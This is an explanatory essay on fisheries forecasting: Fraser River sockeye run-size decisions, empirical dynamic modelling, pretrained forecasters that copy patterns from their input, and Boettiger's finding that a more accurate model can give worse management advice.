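By 28 July 2026, staff had accounted for only 47,400 Early Summer sockeye. They recommended that the panel adopt a run size of 318,000. The panel adopted 540,000 instead because the return of the Early Thompson stocks, one part of the group, was still very uncertain (Fisheries and Oceans Canada, *Fraser River Sockeye In-season Update*, 2026).

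The staff's estimate for the other main part, the Pitt and Nadina stocks, was 77,000 against a forecast of 707,000. For Early Thompson it was 222,000 against a forecast of 450,000. Adding the low estimate for Pitt and Nadina to the pre-season forecast for Early Thompson gives 527,000, close to the panel's number. The panel may have reached its number this way, but this is a guess because the department's summary includes no calculation. If the guess is right, the panel was still trusting the forecast for the stocks it knew least about.

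Three days later the total had reached only 56,200 and test catches were still poor. The panel cut the run size to 200,000. It raised the figure to 250,000 on 11 August, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Fraser River Sockeye Update* (2026), and had settled on 220,000 by 2 October. Compared with that final estimate, the staff's recommendation was 45% too high and the panel's was 145% too high. The group also finished below 318,000, the 10% point of its own forecast, although the total for the whole river was within its forecast interval.

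The override seems to have done little harm, although it greatly increased the catch the rules allowed. At 540,000 they allowed a catch of 142,000 fish, and at 318,000 they would almost certainly have allowed none. The Pacific Salmon Commission's *Regulatory Announcement* (2026) kept the panel's waters closed to commercial fishing on the day of the override, and they were still closed when the panel reversed it. The commission's *No. 4 Weekly Report* (2026) puts the season's total catch of Fraser sockeye to 31 July at about 4,100, nearly all from test boats. First Nations food fisheries were open at sea, and the department extended them to 5 August at the time of the override, but they had caught fewer than 200 Fraser sockeye by the end of July.

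The panel clearly replaced the staff's recommendation with a worse one, but this is weak evidence about whether it usually does so. The staff's number was also too high, so the panel had good reason to doubt it. But uncertainty about the Early Thompson fish was no reason in itself to raise the number rather than lower it. The panel also acted about a week before it expected the middle of the run to pass the test boats in Juan de Fuca Strait, and its choice would have looked wise if the run had been late.

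A fair test would compare the staff's recommendation, the panel's decision and the final run size over many seasons. It would have to include meetings where the panel agreed with its staff, and overrides that turned out well and attracted no attention. It would also have to weigh overestimates and underestimates of run size separately, since overestimates endanger spawners and underestimates deprive fishers of catch.

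### What caution cost in 2025

In 2025 the run was much larger than forecast. SeafoodSource's *Massive Fraser River sockeye run elicits both optimism, frustration* reports that commercial fishers complained because DFO allowed them only about 2% of the fish. Christina Burridge, who leads the British Columbia Seafood Alliance, an industry group, said that the department never revised its catch limits as the run grew. Michael Griswold, a former fisher who had served on the Pacific Salmon Commission for 40 years, resigned in protest.

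The commission's figures support the 2%. By 12 September the Canadian commercial fleet had caught about 159,000 of the 8.8 million Fraser sockeye. Another 1% of the run would have been 88,000 fish, more than half the fleet's catch for the season. The total catch was much larger, at about 1.24 million fish or 14% of the run, because First Nations took about 729,000 and US commercial boats about 297,000.

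By then, the counts had led the panel to raise its estimate of the run to 9.275 million, more than three times the median forecast. If Burridge is right, the department left its catch limits unchanged despite the higher estimate. Fishers stand to gain from looser limits, but Greg Taylor, a fisheries adviser to the conservation group Watershed Watch, also thought the department should have loosened them once enough fish had escaped to spawn.

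There was a case for limiting the catch, because strong and weak stocks migrate together and a net at sea catches both. By early September 2025, sonar had counted 1.5 million sockeye in the Chilko River, but only 59 had passed the counting fence on Sweltzer Creek, the endangered Cultus Lake stock's route home. Dionne and colleagues report that a 2017 review of 19 populations found seven to be of significant conservation concern. The river was also about 3°C warmer than usual on 11 September, and sockeye swim less well above 18°C and die in large numbers above 20°C. Even if the count at Mission looks comfortably above the spawning target, too few fish may reach the spawning grounds.

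Fishing close to the home river avoids some of this conflict. In 2026 the department opened a fishery for pink salmon, a different species, at Phillips Arm on the British Columbia coast, after surveyors confirmed that enough fish were spawning. Boats there had little risk of catching other stocks. The campaign group Living Oceans praises that opening in *Salmon 2026* (2026), but also says the department is cutting the contracts of the people who walk and paddle the streams to count spawners. The number of spawners on the Fraser in 2026 will be the main input to the forecast for 2030.

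## Forecasting fish stocks without equations

Many of the models behind the Fraser sockeye forecasts assume a curve that links the number of spawners to the number of fish that return. If the true relationship has another shape, or changes with conditions at sea, more data won't fix the forecast. Empirical dynamic modelling (EDM) doesn't assume a curve. It searches the record for past situations that resemble the present one and forecasts from what happened next. George Sugihara and Robert May introduced this kind of forecasting to ecology in 1990. AI systems that learn from data also lack built-in equations for fish, so tests of EDM help show what such systems can do.

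### Adding last year's count

Suppose a yearly survey counts the young fish joining a stock. The first 14 counts, in millions, are 24, 53, 80, 51, 14, 42, 90, 48, 29, 62, 70, 49, 20 and 50. The past counts closest to the latest one, 50, are 51 and 49, which were followed by 14 and 20. This suggests that the next count will crash to about 17.

But the counts of 51 and 49 came as the stock was falling from a peak, and now it is rising. EDM captures the difference by using last year's count as a second coordinate. The present becomes the point (20, 50) on a graph, and every earlier pair of consecutive counts becomes another point. The three nearest points are:

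| Years | Counts | Distance from (20, 50) | Weight | Next count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 24, 53 | 5 | 0.368 | 80 |
| 5 and 6 | 14, 42 | 10 | 0.135 | 90 |
| 9 and 10 | 29, 62 | 15 | 0.050 | 70 |

The forecast is the weighted average of the last column, about 82 million. This procedure is called simplex projection, and its weights come from a simple formula:

weight = exp(−d / d₁)

Here d is a point's distance from the present, and d₁ is the nearest point's distance. The number of coordinates is the embedding dimension, E, and the method uses E + 1 neighbours. To choose E, forecasters hide each known year in turn, predict it from the others, and keep the value whose predictions correlate best with the real counts.

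The theory behind this is a 1981 theorem by the Dutch mathematician Floris Takens. It shows that in a system that follows fixed rules and settles into a lasting pattern of behaviour (an attractor), enough past values of one variable can stand in for all the variables that nobody measured. Munch, Brias and colleagues (2019), in *Frequently asked questions about nonlinear dynamics and empirical dynamic modelling*, give the example of a fish population that migrates between two sites but is counted at only one. Last year's count predicts how many fish that site would have now without migration. Any difference between that prediction and this year's count must come from migrants, so the two counts together reveal how many fish the other site held. In their simulation, a model with the extra count made better forecasts than a model without it for up to eight steps ahead.

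The theorem's guarantee applies to perfect data, but real records are short and noisy. Edwards, Rogers and Holt (2024), in *Explaining empirical dynamic modelling using verbal, graphical and mathematical approaches*, applied simplex projection to 100 years of simulated salmon numbers. Like many users of EDM, they forecast the change from one year to the next. The predicted changes correlated at 0.83 with the real ones, but the population sizes they implied correlated at only 0.54, so a manager should ask which correlation a developer is reporting. For the year after the record ended, the method forecast a negative number of fish, because it averaged several past changes and added that average to a population already close to zero. Edwards and colleagues suggest replacing such forecasts with the smallest population on record.

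### The S-map and its tuning parameter

A second method, the S-map, uses every past point instead of a few neighbours. It fits a linear equation to them by regression and gives nearby points more influence:

weight = exp(−θ × d / D)

D is the average distance from the present point to all the past ones, and θ (theta) controls how local the fit is. If θ is zero, every point has a weight of 1 and the S-map is an ordinary linear regression. In the example, D is about 39. With θ = 2, the nearest point has a weight of 0.78 and the farthest has 0.03.

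The forecaster tries several values of θ. If a value above zero predicts better, the effect of one variable probably depends on the state of the others. For example, warm water might help young salmon when food is plentiful and harm them when it is scarce. The invented stock above is regular enough that θ can stay at zero. Plain regression with θ = 0 forecasts 80 million, almost the same as simplex projection. Nearly all of the improvement over the first guess of 17 comes from adding last year's count.

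### A contest with the correct equations

In 2013 Charles Perretti, Stephan Munch and George Sugihara reported that EDM and similar methods, which assume no equations, could forecast better than the correct equations. They simulated populations with four known models, added measurement error, and fitted the same models to the noisy data. The equation-free forecasts were more accurate than those of the fitted models, and the paper reported the same result for experimental data.

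The simplest of the four models was the logistic map:

next year's population = r × N × (1 − N/K)

N is this year's population, and K sets the scale. With r = 3.7, the value they used, the population is chaotic, which means that tiny differences in starting size grow large. If one population starts at 40% of K and another at 41%, they are at 88.8% and 89.5% after one year, and at 53% and 83% after ten.

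Chaos makes it hard to fit a model in the usual way, by choosing the parameter values that best match the whole record. Even the correct equation's predictions soon drift away from the data if the starting point is slightly wrong. After that, their typical error is about 41% larger than the error from predicting the average every year. The fitting procedure therefore favoured values of r that were too low, which give a steady population, and treated the real fluctuations as measurement error.

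Hartig and Dormann (2013), in *Does “model-free” forecasting really outperform the “true” model?*, showed that a small change solves this problem for the logistic map. They cut the 50-year training record into ten five-year pieces and restarted the model in each, so that errors had little time to grow. Their estimates of r were almost unbiased. The refitted model forecast nearly as well as one with the true values, and its short-term errors were smaller than those Perretti's team had published for the equation-free methods. But Hartig and Dormann did not rerun those methods, and they tested only one of the four models. Their forecasts also started from the true population size, as in the original study, which no fisheries manager knows.

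Perretti and his co-authors answered that ecologists don't have the correct equations for real populations. They called this "the true model myth", according to *Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?*, a later defence of equations. Munch and colleagues have since shown how misleading a wrong equation can be. They simulated 4,000 communities of up to 50 species, 1,168 of them chaotic, and fitted a single-species Ricker model, the curve used for Fraser sockeye, to each species. Every fitted model implied a stable population.

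Hartig and Dormann found that the fitting method, not the equation, caused the original result, at least for the logistic map. The reply about real populations is also correct, but it gives a reason to distrust equations without showing that EDM forecasts real fish any better. Munch and colleagues themselves expect a mechanistic model to beat EDM when the model's structure is close to the truth.

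The defence of equations raises a separate objection, that equation-free forecasts have "unknown reliability". Scientists can check whether a fitted equation reproduces the data and, if it does, run it many times to see how uncertain its forecasts are. Some versions of EDM now partly answer the objection by using Gaussian processes, a statistical technique that gives each forecast an error range. Forecasters still have to compare those ranges with later counts, as they do on the Fraser.

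### Nine sockeye stocks

In *Equation-free Mechanistic Ecosystem Forecasting using Empirical Dynamic Modeling*, Ye, Beamish and colleagues (2015) compared empirical dynamic modeling (EDM) with the Ricker model on data from nine Fraser River sockeye stocks. EDM forecast the returns more accurately and precisely. Adding environmental data significantly improved the EDM forecasts but not the Ricker ones.

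The river's history suggests why. Quanta Magazine's *A Twisted Path to Equation-Free Prediction* recounts that in the early decades of the record, sockeye numbers tended to rise when the sea surface cooled, but this relationship broke down in the mid-1970s. An equation with one fixed temperature effect will fail after such a change, whereas EDM can let the effect vary with the state of the stock. *Predicting the Future in a Nonlinear World* (Ye, Deyle and Sugihara, 2015) describes a similar case in California, where researchers disagreed about whether sea temperature and the number of young sardines were correlated. Some temperature measures nevertheless improved EDM forecasts of sardine abundance.

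The researchers also forecast the 2014 return of Late Shuswap sockeye before it happened. EDM predicted 4.5 to 9.1 million fish and the official forecast was 6.9 to 20 million, according to UC San Diego's *New Technique Improves Forecasts for Canada’s Prized Salmon Fishery*. About 8.8 million came back. Both ranges contained the result, but EDM's was narrower and would have been more useful for planning. However, the return was close to the top of EDM's range, and one stock in one year cannot show whether such ranges are usually wide enough.

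Sockeye may also suit EDM unusually well. When ecologists tried 49 forecasting models on a wide range of wild populations, the most accurate one repeated the latest observation. More complex models did worse, except on species with strong cycles like those of several Fraser stocks. In *Improving forecasts of sockeye salmon (Oncorhynchus nerka) with parametric and nonparametric models*, Ovando, Cunningham and colleagues tested models with and without fixed equations in Bristol Bay, Alaska. Individual models could reduce the error for each river system by an average of 15% compared with a benchmark, a worthwhile gain that would still leave most of the uncertainty in place.

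### When models predict the output of models

The largest comparison covers 134 fish populations from 36 species, each with at least 25 years of data. *Circularity in fisheries data weakens real world prediction* (Giron-Nava, Munch and colleagues, 2020) groups them by the source of their recruitment figures. For 53 populations, the figures came from an assessment that already assumed a relationship between stock size and recruitment. The other 81 had more direct data. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and recorded recruitment.

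| Forecasting method | Model-derived data | More direct data |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment proportional to stock size | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Ricker curve | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Beverton-Holt curve | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Average of these three | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| EDM (S-map) | 0.59 | 0.62 |

(The Beverton-Holt curve levels off as the stock grows, whereas the Ricker curve eventually falls.)

A correlation of 0.13 means that a model accounts for less than 2% of the variation in recruitment. The standard models did much better on the model-derived data because those data partly reflected the same assumptions. If an assessment uses a curve to fill gaps and smooth out noise, a similar curve will fit the resulting data well, regardless of how recruitment actually varied.

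Many of the "direct" data were estimates from sequential population analysis rather than raw counts. This method rebuilds past year classes much as the northern cod assessors did. The two groups also contain different populations, so differences between the fish may explain some of the gap between 0.39 and 0.13.

EDM's scores should be discounted more than the standard models' scores. The standard models could use only the current stock size. For EDM, Giron-Nava and colleagues tried all 63 combinations of six series (recruitment and stock size for the current year and each of the two years before), tuned θ, and reported the highest correlation for each population. The best of 63 useless, unrelated forecasts scored against 25 years of data would typically reach a correlation between 0.4 and 0.5 by luck. The real combinations overlap heavily, so luck would have helped them less, but the published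 figures don't show how much less.

Leaked information may also have inflated EDM's scores. Edwards and colleagues found that rEDM, the software package used in the study, does not by default exclude neighbours whose coordinates include the value it is trying to predict. Giron-Nava and colleagues describe leaving out only the target point, which may not have been enough to prevent this. A fairer comparison would give every method the same inputs, choose the settings on early years and score the forecasts on later ones. EDM might still forecast better, because past recruitment and stock sizes contain information that a simple curve ignores, but the gap would probably be smaller than 0.62 to 0.13.

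Storch, Glaser and colleagues (2017), in *Stock assessment and end-to-end ecosystem models alter dynamics of fisheries data*, found other signs that models change the data. They used EDM to forecast four kinds of time series from the California coast. The forecasts' average correlation with the data was 0.26 for commercial landings, 0.56 for surveys of fish eggs and larvae, 0.67 for stock assessment output, and 0.86 for output from Atlantis, an ecosystem model that itself uses assessment output. The models had also removed much of the state-dependent behaviour that the S-map detects, which appeared in 59% of the usable landings series and 43% of the survey series, but in only 18% of the assessment series and 15% of the Atlantis series.

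Some of this smoothing is intentional, since assessments are meant to filter out measurement error. Storch and colleagues therefore added random noise to the model output. The noisier output was harder to predict, but the share of state-dependent series hardly changed, so a lack of noise cannot explain the difference. Landings are an imperfect comparison because they also depend on prices and fishing effort, but the surveys showed the same pattern.

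An AI system trained on the output of stock assessments could learn the assessors' equations and appear to have learned how fish stocks behave. Testing it on held-back data would not expose the problem if the same equations produced that data. Developers should test the system on survey counts that no assessment has processed. They should also train it only on estimates that existed at the time of each forecast. Today's estimates for northern cod in 1987 draw on decades of later data, so a system trained on them would look far better informed than any adviser could have been that year.

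### What the record has to contain

EDM needs a long record because it can use only situations that have occurred before. Munch and colleagues often see clear improvements with more than 30 years of data, especially for short-lived species. In several species, EDM explained over half the variation in recruitment when the record was ten times as long as the average age at maturity, which is 40 years for a fish that matures at four. The number of coordinates that a record can support grows roughly with the square root of its length, so 50 years supports about seven. EDM works poorly for rockfish, some of which live longer than their populations have been monitored. When measurement error is large, simpler linear models are likely to do better.

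The past must also remain a good guide to the present. Short-term forecasts can tolerate slow change. In one simulation by Munch and colleagues, the growth rate of a prey species tripled over the course of the record and the forecasts were still useful. Faster change made them worse, and a steady trend is a poor fit for a method that relies on repetition. Definitions can also change. Quanta reports that Canada's fisheries department had changed how it defines salmon stocks since 1950, so old and new counts may not measure quite the same thing.

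These limitations matter most when a manager asks about an action that nobody has tried. In the worked example, simplex projection cannot forecast more than 90 million fish or fewer than 14 million, because it only averages past results. Forecasters can add the catch as another coordinate, but if the catch limit has always been between 100 and 125 tonnes, the nearest neighbours to a limit of 50 tonnes will be years with a limit of 100. An S-map can extend its line to 50 tonnes, but that is extrapolation, as it would be with an equation.

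Good management widens this gap in the record. Managers usually lower the catch when a stock looks small, so the data contain few years with both a small stock and a heavy catch. A forecaster trained on these data will be least reliable at predicting what happens when a small stock is fished heavily, which is the mistake managers most need to avoid.

### Combining equations with data

Some researchers use equations for the parts of a system they understand and data for the rest. *Hybrid Modeling and Prediction of Dynamical Systems* (2017) replaces some of a model's equations with forecasts made directly from data and feeds these forecasts into the remaining equations. In its examples, this improved short-term predictions when the model's initial parameter values were very uncertain.

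Deyle and colleagues (2022) built a hybrid model of Lake Geneva, where decades of phosphorus pollution had fed algae and depleted the oxygen in deep water. As Edwards and colleagues explain, it combines a physical model of the lake with an EDM analysis of its biology and chemistry. The results suggested that a 3°C rise in air temperature would affect water quality about as much as the previous century's pollution had. The physics of heat and mixing should still hold in a warmer lake, so equations are a reasonable choice for the physical part. The biological part is less secure because it is based on data from a cooler lake, and its forecasts depend on algae and oxygen responding to new conditions much as they did to the most similar past ones.

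According to Quanta, no fishery commission had built EDM into its management by 2015, partly because only Sugihara and his colleagues had access to the algorithms. He has since released the software, and scientists have used EDM in assessments of Gulf of Mexico shrimp. Shrimp are a sensible place to start because they live only a year or two, so a few decades of surveys cover many generations.

### Pretrained models that copy

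A newer kind of forecaster also works without equations for the system. Developers train a large neural network on a huge collection of time series, such as electricity use, sales and weather. A user then gives the network the recent history of a new series, and it predicts the next values without further training. Such a model could forecast a fish stock in seconds, even if its training data included nothing about fish.

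In *Context Parroting*, Zhang and Gilpin (2025) examined how these pretrained models forecast physical systems, including chaotic ones. The models often found an earlier stretch of the input that resembled the latest values and copied what came next. Otherwise, they tended to drift towards the average. Zhang and Gilpin then wrote a simple program that only copied, and it beat the leading pretrained models on chaotic systems, turbulence and recordings of heartbeats, using a tiny fraction of the computing power.

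Copying in this way is close to simplex projection with a single neighbour. It works well if the input is long and contains a good match, but the data for a fish stock may cover only 40 years, and there might be no year among them that resembles one of record heat.

Pretrained models can do more than copy if their training suits the task. In *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) trained a model on about 20,000 simulated chaotic systems, and it could forecast chaotic systems that were not in its training data. That skill may not carry over to short, noisy fishery records. A manager can easily test this by comparing the model's forecasts for past years with three others: one that repeats the latest count, one that copies the closest match and one from EDM. If the pretrained model can't beat all three, there is little reason to pay for it.

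## Simulated fisheries in which the more accurate model gave worse advice

A manager choosing between EDM, a Ricker curve and a pretrained network would normally pick the one that forecasts best. This is usually sensible, but *The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) describes two simulated fisheries in which it leads to worse results. Carl Boettiger, an environmental scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says managers are in a forecast trap when they follow the most accurate model, get a poor result, and accept it as the best available because the model predicted it.

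Boettiger had to use simulations because nobody can manage the same real stock twice or calculate the best result it could have given.

### Bass, cormorants and herring

In the first simulation, striped bass and cormorants both eat river herring. At the start, the manager chooses how hard to fish for bass and for herring, and cannot change either level later. Half of the manager's score depends on conserving cormorants, a quarter on the bass catch, and a quarter on the herring catch. The manager can count the bass and the cormorants but not the herring, which are really three competing species.

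Boettiger gave the manager two simplified models. Both are consistent with the limited past data and treat the herring as one species. Model A has roughly the right food web, but its figures for herring growth are inaccurate because nobody counts herring. Model B leaves out the link between bass and herring and oversimplifies the one between cormorants and herring.

Boettiger then worked out the best fishing levels according to each model and applied them to the simulated system. Under model A's advice, the animals declined steadily, as the model had forecast, and the manager got only 38% of the attainable score. Under model B's advice, the manager got almost the full score, even though the model forecast too many bass and too few cormorants, and the actual numbers fell well outside its predicted ranges.

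A manager using model A would have seen the decline coming and believed every alternative was worse. The accurate forecasts could not test that belief, because they covered only the fishing levels the manager had chosen. This simulation does not show why model B's advice was so good, and the model's errors may have cancelled out. The cause is easier to see in Boettiger's second simulation, because it has only one stock.

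### Why the peak of the growth curve matters

Boettiger's explanation relies on a result from Reed's *Optimal escapement levels in stochastic and deterministic harvesting models* (1979). Under certain conditions, the best long-term policy is to keep escapement the same every year and not fish when the stock is below that level. If next year's catch is worth as much as this year's, the best escapement is the stock size at which growth is highest.

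To see why, let f(x) be next year's average stock if x fish escape this year. Leaving one more fish costs one fish of catch now and adds f′(x) fish next year, where f′ is the slope of f. If a fish caught next year is worth δ times as much as one caught now, it pays to leave more fish until

f′(x) = 1/δ

With δ = 1, the slope is 1. An extra fish left in the water then adds only itself to next year's stock, which means that growth has reached its peak. (Boettiger's preprint prints the condition as f(x) = x/δ. With δ = 1 that would describe a stock that doesn't grow at all and so has no surplus to catch, which must be a misprint.)

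The result holds only if random variation is small. Boettiger (2012), in *Value of information*, also notes that in Reed's model only future growth is random, and the manager knows the current stock exactly. No real manager has that knowledge, and when survey errors are large, a constant escapement may not be the best policy.

Suppose a stock's true yearly growth is 0.8x(1 − x/100), where x is the stock size in thousands of tonnes. Growth peaks at 20 when the stock is 50, so the best policy is to leave 50 after each harvest (the escapement) and catch 20 a year. With a yearly discount factor of δ = 0.99, the best escapement falls only to 49.4. The manager doesn't know the true growth function and has two models, one with too low a growth rate and one with too low a carrying capacity.

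| | Growth rate | Capacity | Best escapement | Predicted catch | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True stock | 0.8 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Slow-growth model | 0.3 | 100 | 50 | 7.5 | 20 |
| Low-capacity model | 1.28 | 40 | 20 | 12.8 | 12.8 |

The slow-growth model predicts that a stock of 50 will grow to 57.5, but the survey finds 70. Its advice is still perfect if the manager uses the model to set the escapement, because its growth curve peaks in the right place and the fishers take everything above 50. A manager who instead used its forecast to set a fixed quota of 7.5 would give up most of the catch.

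The low-capacity model recommends an escapement of 20 and predicts growth of 12.8 at that stock size. True growth there is also 12.8 (0.8 × 20 × 0.8). Following the recommendation keeps the stock at 20, where the model's growth curve crosses the true curve, so the forecast is exactly right every year even though the fishery loses 36% of the attainable catch.

Because the low-capacity model makes no error, it is both performatively stable and performatively optimal in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms. Both terms concern forecasting error, not the size of the catch.

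### One stock and three models

Boettiger's second simulation adds random variation. Each year the manager learns the size of the stock and sets a total allowable catch, aiming for the highest long-term catch. Models 1 and 2 are logistic curves. The simulated stock follows model 3, which the manager doesn't have. An earlier manuscript of the paper, *The Forecast Trap* (2021), gives the equation for model 3:

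growth = 0.002 × Y⁴ × (1 − Y/10)

Y is the escapement. The manuscript also gives the growth rates and capacities of the other two models, and the rest of this table follows from them.

| Model | Growth rate, capacity | Growth peaks at | Predicted growth there | True growth there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 16 | 8 | 8.00 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.5, 10 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 3 (true) | not logistic | 8 | 1.64 | 1.64 |

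For each model, Boettiger used an algorithm that in effect considers every possible sequence of catches and finds the policy that would be best if the model were true, so poor use of the forecasts cannot explain a bad result. He ran 100 simulations of 100 years each and scored the forecasts with a rule that penalises both misses and needlessly wide ranges. Under this rule, no forecast can score better on average than the true probabilities. The models had not been fitted to the observations used for scoring, so overfitting (matching the quirks of past data) cannot explain the result either.

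Model 2's forecasts were far more accurate than model 1's, whether or not the stock was fished. But model 2's policy led to overfishing, while model 1's policy was almost identical to the best one and produced both a larger stock and a larger catch.

Boettiger writes that a manager using model 2 would see little sign of a fault, because stock sizes and catches kept matching its predictions. The manuscript's equations suggest a looser match. At an escapement of 5, model 2 predicts an average stock of 6.25 the next year, but the true average is about 5.63. Model 2 allows for random variation of about 7.5%, so a 10% shortfall would look ordinary in any one year. But it would recur every year, and the catch would average half of what the model predicted. If the 2022 simulations used the same values, a manager who averaged the errors over five or ten years would have noticed the shortfall. Fisheries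 scientists look for the same kind of one-sided error when they test for retrospective error. The low-capacity model in the worked example is harder to detect because its predictions have no error.

### A similar problem in medicine

A related problem can arise in medicine. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital treats only patients whom a model predicts will live for another six months. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients now die even sooner. The model still distinguishes patients who die sooner from those who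 live longer at least as well as before.

The example is hypothetical, but van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such cases can arise with ordinary treatment effects. Their proof covers a simple setting where the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the model uses one additional yes-or-no fact about each patient. They also prove that a model whose probabilities are accurate both before and after the hospital starts using it is useless for choosing treatments, because using it did not change patients' outcomes.

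The second proof doesn't carry over directly to fisheries. The hospital's model predicts survival without considering the treatment, whereas a fishery model predicts the stock for each possible catch. Such a model can be accurate both before and after the catch changes. The low-capacity model fails because it is accurate only for the escapement it recommends.

### When learning makes the results worse

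The value of information is the expected result of a decision made with the information, minus the expected result of the same decision made without it. This value can be negative if the information favours the wrong model and the manager finds it convincing. People usually assume that it can't be negative, since a manager can ignore useless information.

In the worked example, suppose past fishing has kept the stock near 20. The slow-growth model would have predicted yearly growth of 4.8 and the low-capacity model 12.8, and actual growth was 12.8. A manager who trusted the slow-growth model and never looked at the record would catch 20 a year once the stock had recovered. A manager who studied the record would switch to the low-capacity model and catch 12.8 a year, so the value of the record is −7.2 a year.

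Economists have studied this kind of mistaken learning in general terms. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014), by Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo, shows that people who consider only incorrect models can settle on wrong beliefs that depend on their own actions, even if they keep experimenting. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) adds that the value of experimentation can be negative in dynamic settings, where today's action changes tomorrow's situation, but not in static ones. This value is the gain the decision-maker expects, whereas Boettiger measures the manager's actual gains or losses.

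To test learning in his second simulation, Boettiger let the manager update the probability of each model every year and set catches accordingly. The manager started 99% sure of model 1, which gives the good advice, but was almost certain of model 2 after one update.

The manuscript's equations show why one observation was enough to overcome prior odds of 99 to 1 in favor of model 1. If 8 units of fish escape, model 1 predicts a stock of 16 the next year, model 2 predicts 8.8, and the true average is about 9.6. Model 1 allows for only about 5% random variation, so its prediction is off by roughly ten standard deviations, while model 2's is off by little more than one.

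The manager who learned ended up with fewer fish and smaller catches than one who never updated. When Boettiger tried 42 candidate models, all logistic curves with different growth rates and capacities, learning still made the results worse, though by somewhat less. He reports changes of −58% with two models and −32% with 42, most likely relative to the value of using model 1 alone. The 2021 manuscript instead puts the two-model result at 31% of model 1's value, a loss of 69%. The equations support a loss of about this size, because once the stock settles at an escapement of 5, it yields 0.63 a year instead of 1.64, which is 62% less.

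This comparison puts learning at a disadvantage because the manager who didn't learn began with 99% confidence in the model that happened to give the best advice, so any change of mind was likely to do harm. Boettiger attributes the greater robustness of the policy without learning to its greater uncertainty, but 99% confidence in one model is not much uncertainty. The simulation proves that the value of information can be negative, but it doesn't show that learning would harm a manager who began without favouring any model.

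### How often this might happen

The 2021 manuscript gives two conditions for the forecast trap. The true model must not be among the candidates, and at least one other model must lead to the same best policy as the true one. Real fisheries always meet the first condition. They probably often meet the second, because managers can choose from only a few simple policies, and many models will lead to the same one. These conditions only make the trap possible, and Boettiger acknowledges that no collection of examples can establish how common it is.

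Simple policies may also make the trap less likely. If a manager can choose only between a low, a medium and a high catch, an accurate model with a slightly misplaced growth peak will often still recommend the right one. The trap occurs only when the accurate model recommends something clearly worse, and neither version of the paper estimates how often that happens. The collapse of northern cod is not an example, because the 1987 assessment was badly wrong about the stock and better estimates would have led to lower catches. The trap is more likely with a stock that people have fished heavily since records began. Its data would cover only years when the stock was small, so a model could underestimate the carrying capacity and still fit every year.

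*Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions* (2024) fitted ecosystem models to data from 110 small experimental communities in the laboratory. Very different sets of parameters fitted the data equally well but gave ambiguous predictions about interventions. A good fit was therefore a poor guide to what an intervention would do, but this result does not show that the best-fitting model gave the worst advice.

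A reply, *Ecosystem Models Can Predict the Consequences of Conservation Management Decisions*, objects that this ignores the progress in developing simpler models for management. Panels of independent experts have reviewed and approved some ecosystem models for US fisheries, and managers on the Atlantic coast use one alongside stock assessments to set reference points for catching forage fish, the small fish that larger species eat. The reply shows that such models can meet demanding standards, but showing that they led to better decisions would require a comparison with decisions made without them.

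Boettiger's group has since tested Reed's policy, constant escapement, in simulated fisheries with more species. *Pretty darn good control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) compared it with a constant harvest rate, which takes the same share of the stock every year. Constant escapement did much better with a single species, but the constant harvest rate did significantly better with three interacting species, two of them fished, even though the simulated manager could count every species exactly. AI systems that learned their own policies did better still in the three-species fishery. Finding one species' growth peak is therefore not enough when fishing it affects the others.

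### Ways out of the trap

Boettiger's main remedy is to use a wider range of models. Their variety matters more than how many there are, since his 42 candidates all had the same basic shape and the manager still lost about a third of the value. EDM could add variety because it doesn't assume a shape. But Boettiger warns that choosing EDM, or any other method, purely for its forecasting skill may increase the risk that the more accurate model gives worse advice. Many developers of AI forecasters choose between models purely on forecasting skill.

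A manager can also try something that none of the models recommends. In the worked example, a manager using the low-capacity model could set the escapement at 30 instead of 20, which would cut the catch from 12.8 to 2.8 for one year. The low-capacity model predicts a stock of 39.6 the next year and the slow-growth model predicts 36.3, but the survey would show 46.8. Keeping the escapement at 30 would then allow a catch of 16.8 a year, and the extra 4 a year would make up for the lost catch in the third year.

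The low-capacity model is still the closer of the two after this experiment, so a manager who only compared their accuracy would go back to an escapement of 20. But both models' forecasts were far too low, which should lead the manager to question the whole set of models, as the managers of North American mallards have had to do. Boettiger adds that experiments are not always a good idea. This one is fairly safe for the fish because it lowers the catch, but the fishing crews would have to get through a year on about a fifth of their usual income.

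Another option is to look for a policy that does acceptably well under every plausible model. An escapement of 28.6 would yield about 82% of the best possible catch if either model's curve had the right shape. On the true stock it would yield 16.3 a year, well above the 12.8 from following the more accurate model. But this compromise depends on keeping the slow-growth model despite its bad forecasts. If the manager had already discarded it, the same search would lead back to an escapement of 20.

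The same problem affects attempts to calculate whether a model is worth its cost. *Cost-benefit analysis of ecosystem modelling to support fisheries management* (2024), which cites Boettiger's warning, suggests running models forward under the decisions they recommend and comparing the benefits with business as usual. If the low-capacity model were used to test its own advice this way, no escapement would outperform 20. The comparison is informative only if other models, built on different assumptions, simulate the fishery.

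Boettiger also describes a rule that needs no forecast. The manager raises the catch slightly if the stock has grown and otherwise lowers it slightly. He considers this rule robust for many kinds of stock, though not optimal. It would help keep a stock steady, but a stock that heavy fishing had reduced to 20 could stay near 20, because the manager would be making small adjustments around a balanced catch and would have no reason to let the stock grow to 50.

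## Bering Sea snow crab: conditions outside the record

Managers raised the catch limit for Bering Sea snow crab in 2018, and a rule that raises the limit whenever a stock has grown would have done the same. Saving Seafood (2018), a fishing-industry news site, reported that the summer survey had found 198,400 tonnes of mature males, up from 84,000 a year earlier. The state of Alaska raised the total allowable catch by 47%, to 12,620 tonnes. National Fisherman's *Surveys show drop in Bristol Bay king and Tanner crab stocks* reported that the survey also recorded one of the largest arrivals of young crab that biologists had seen. By 2021, about 90% of the crab were gone.

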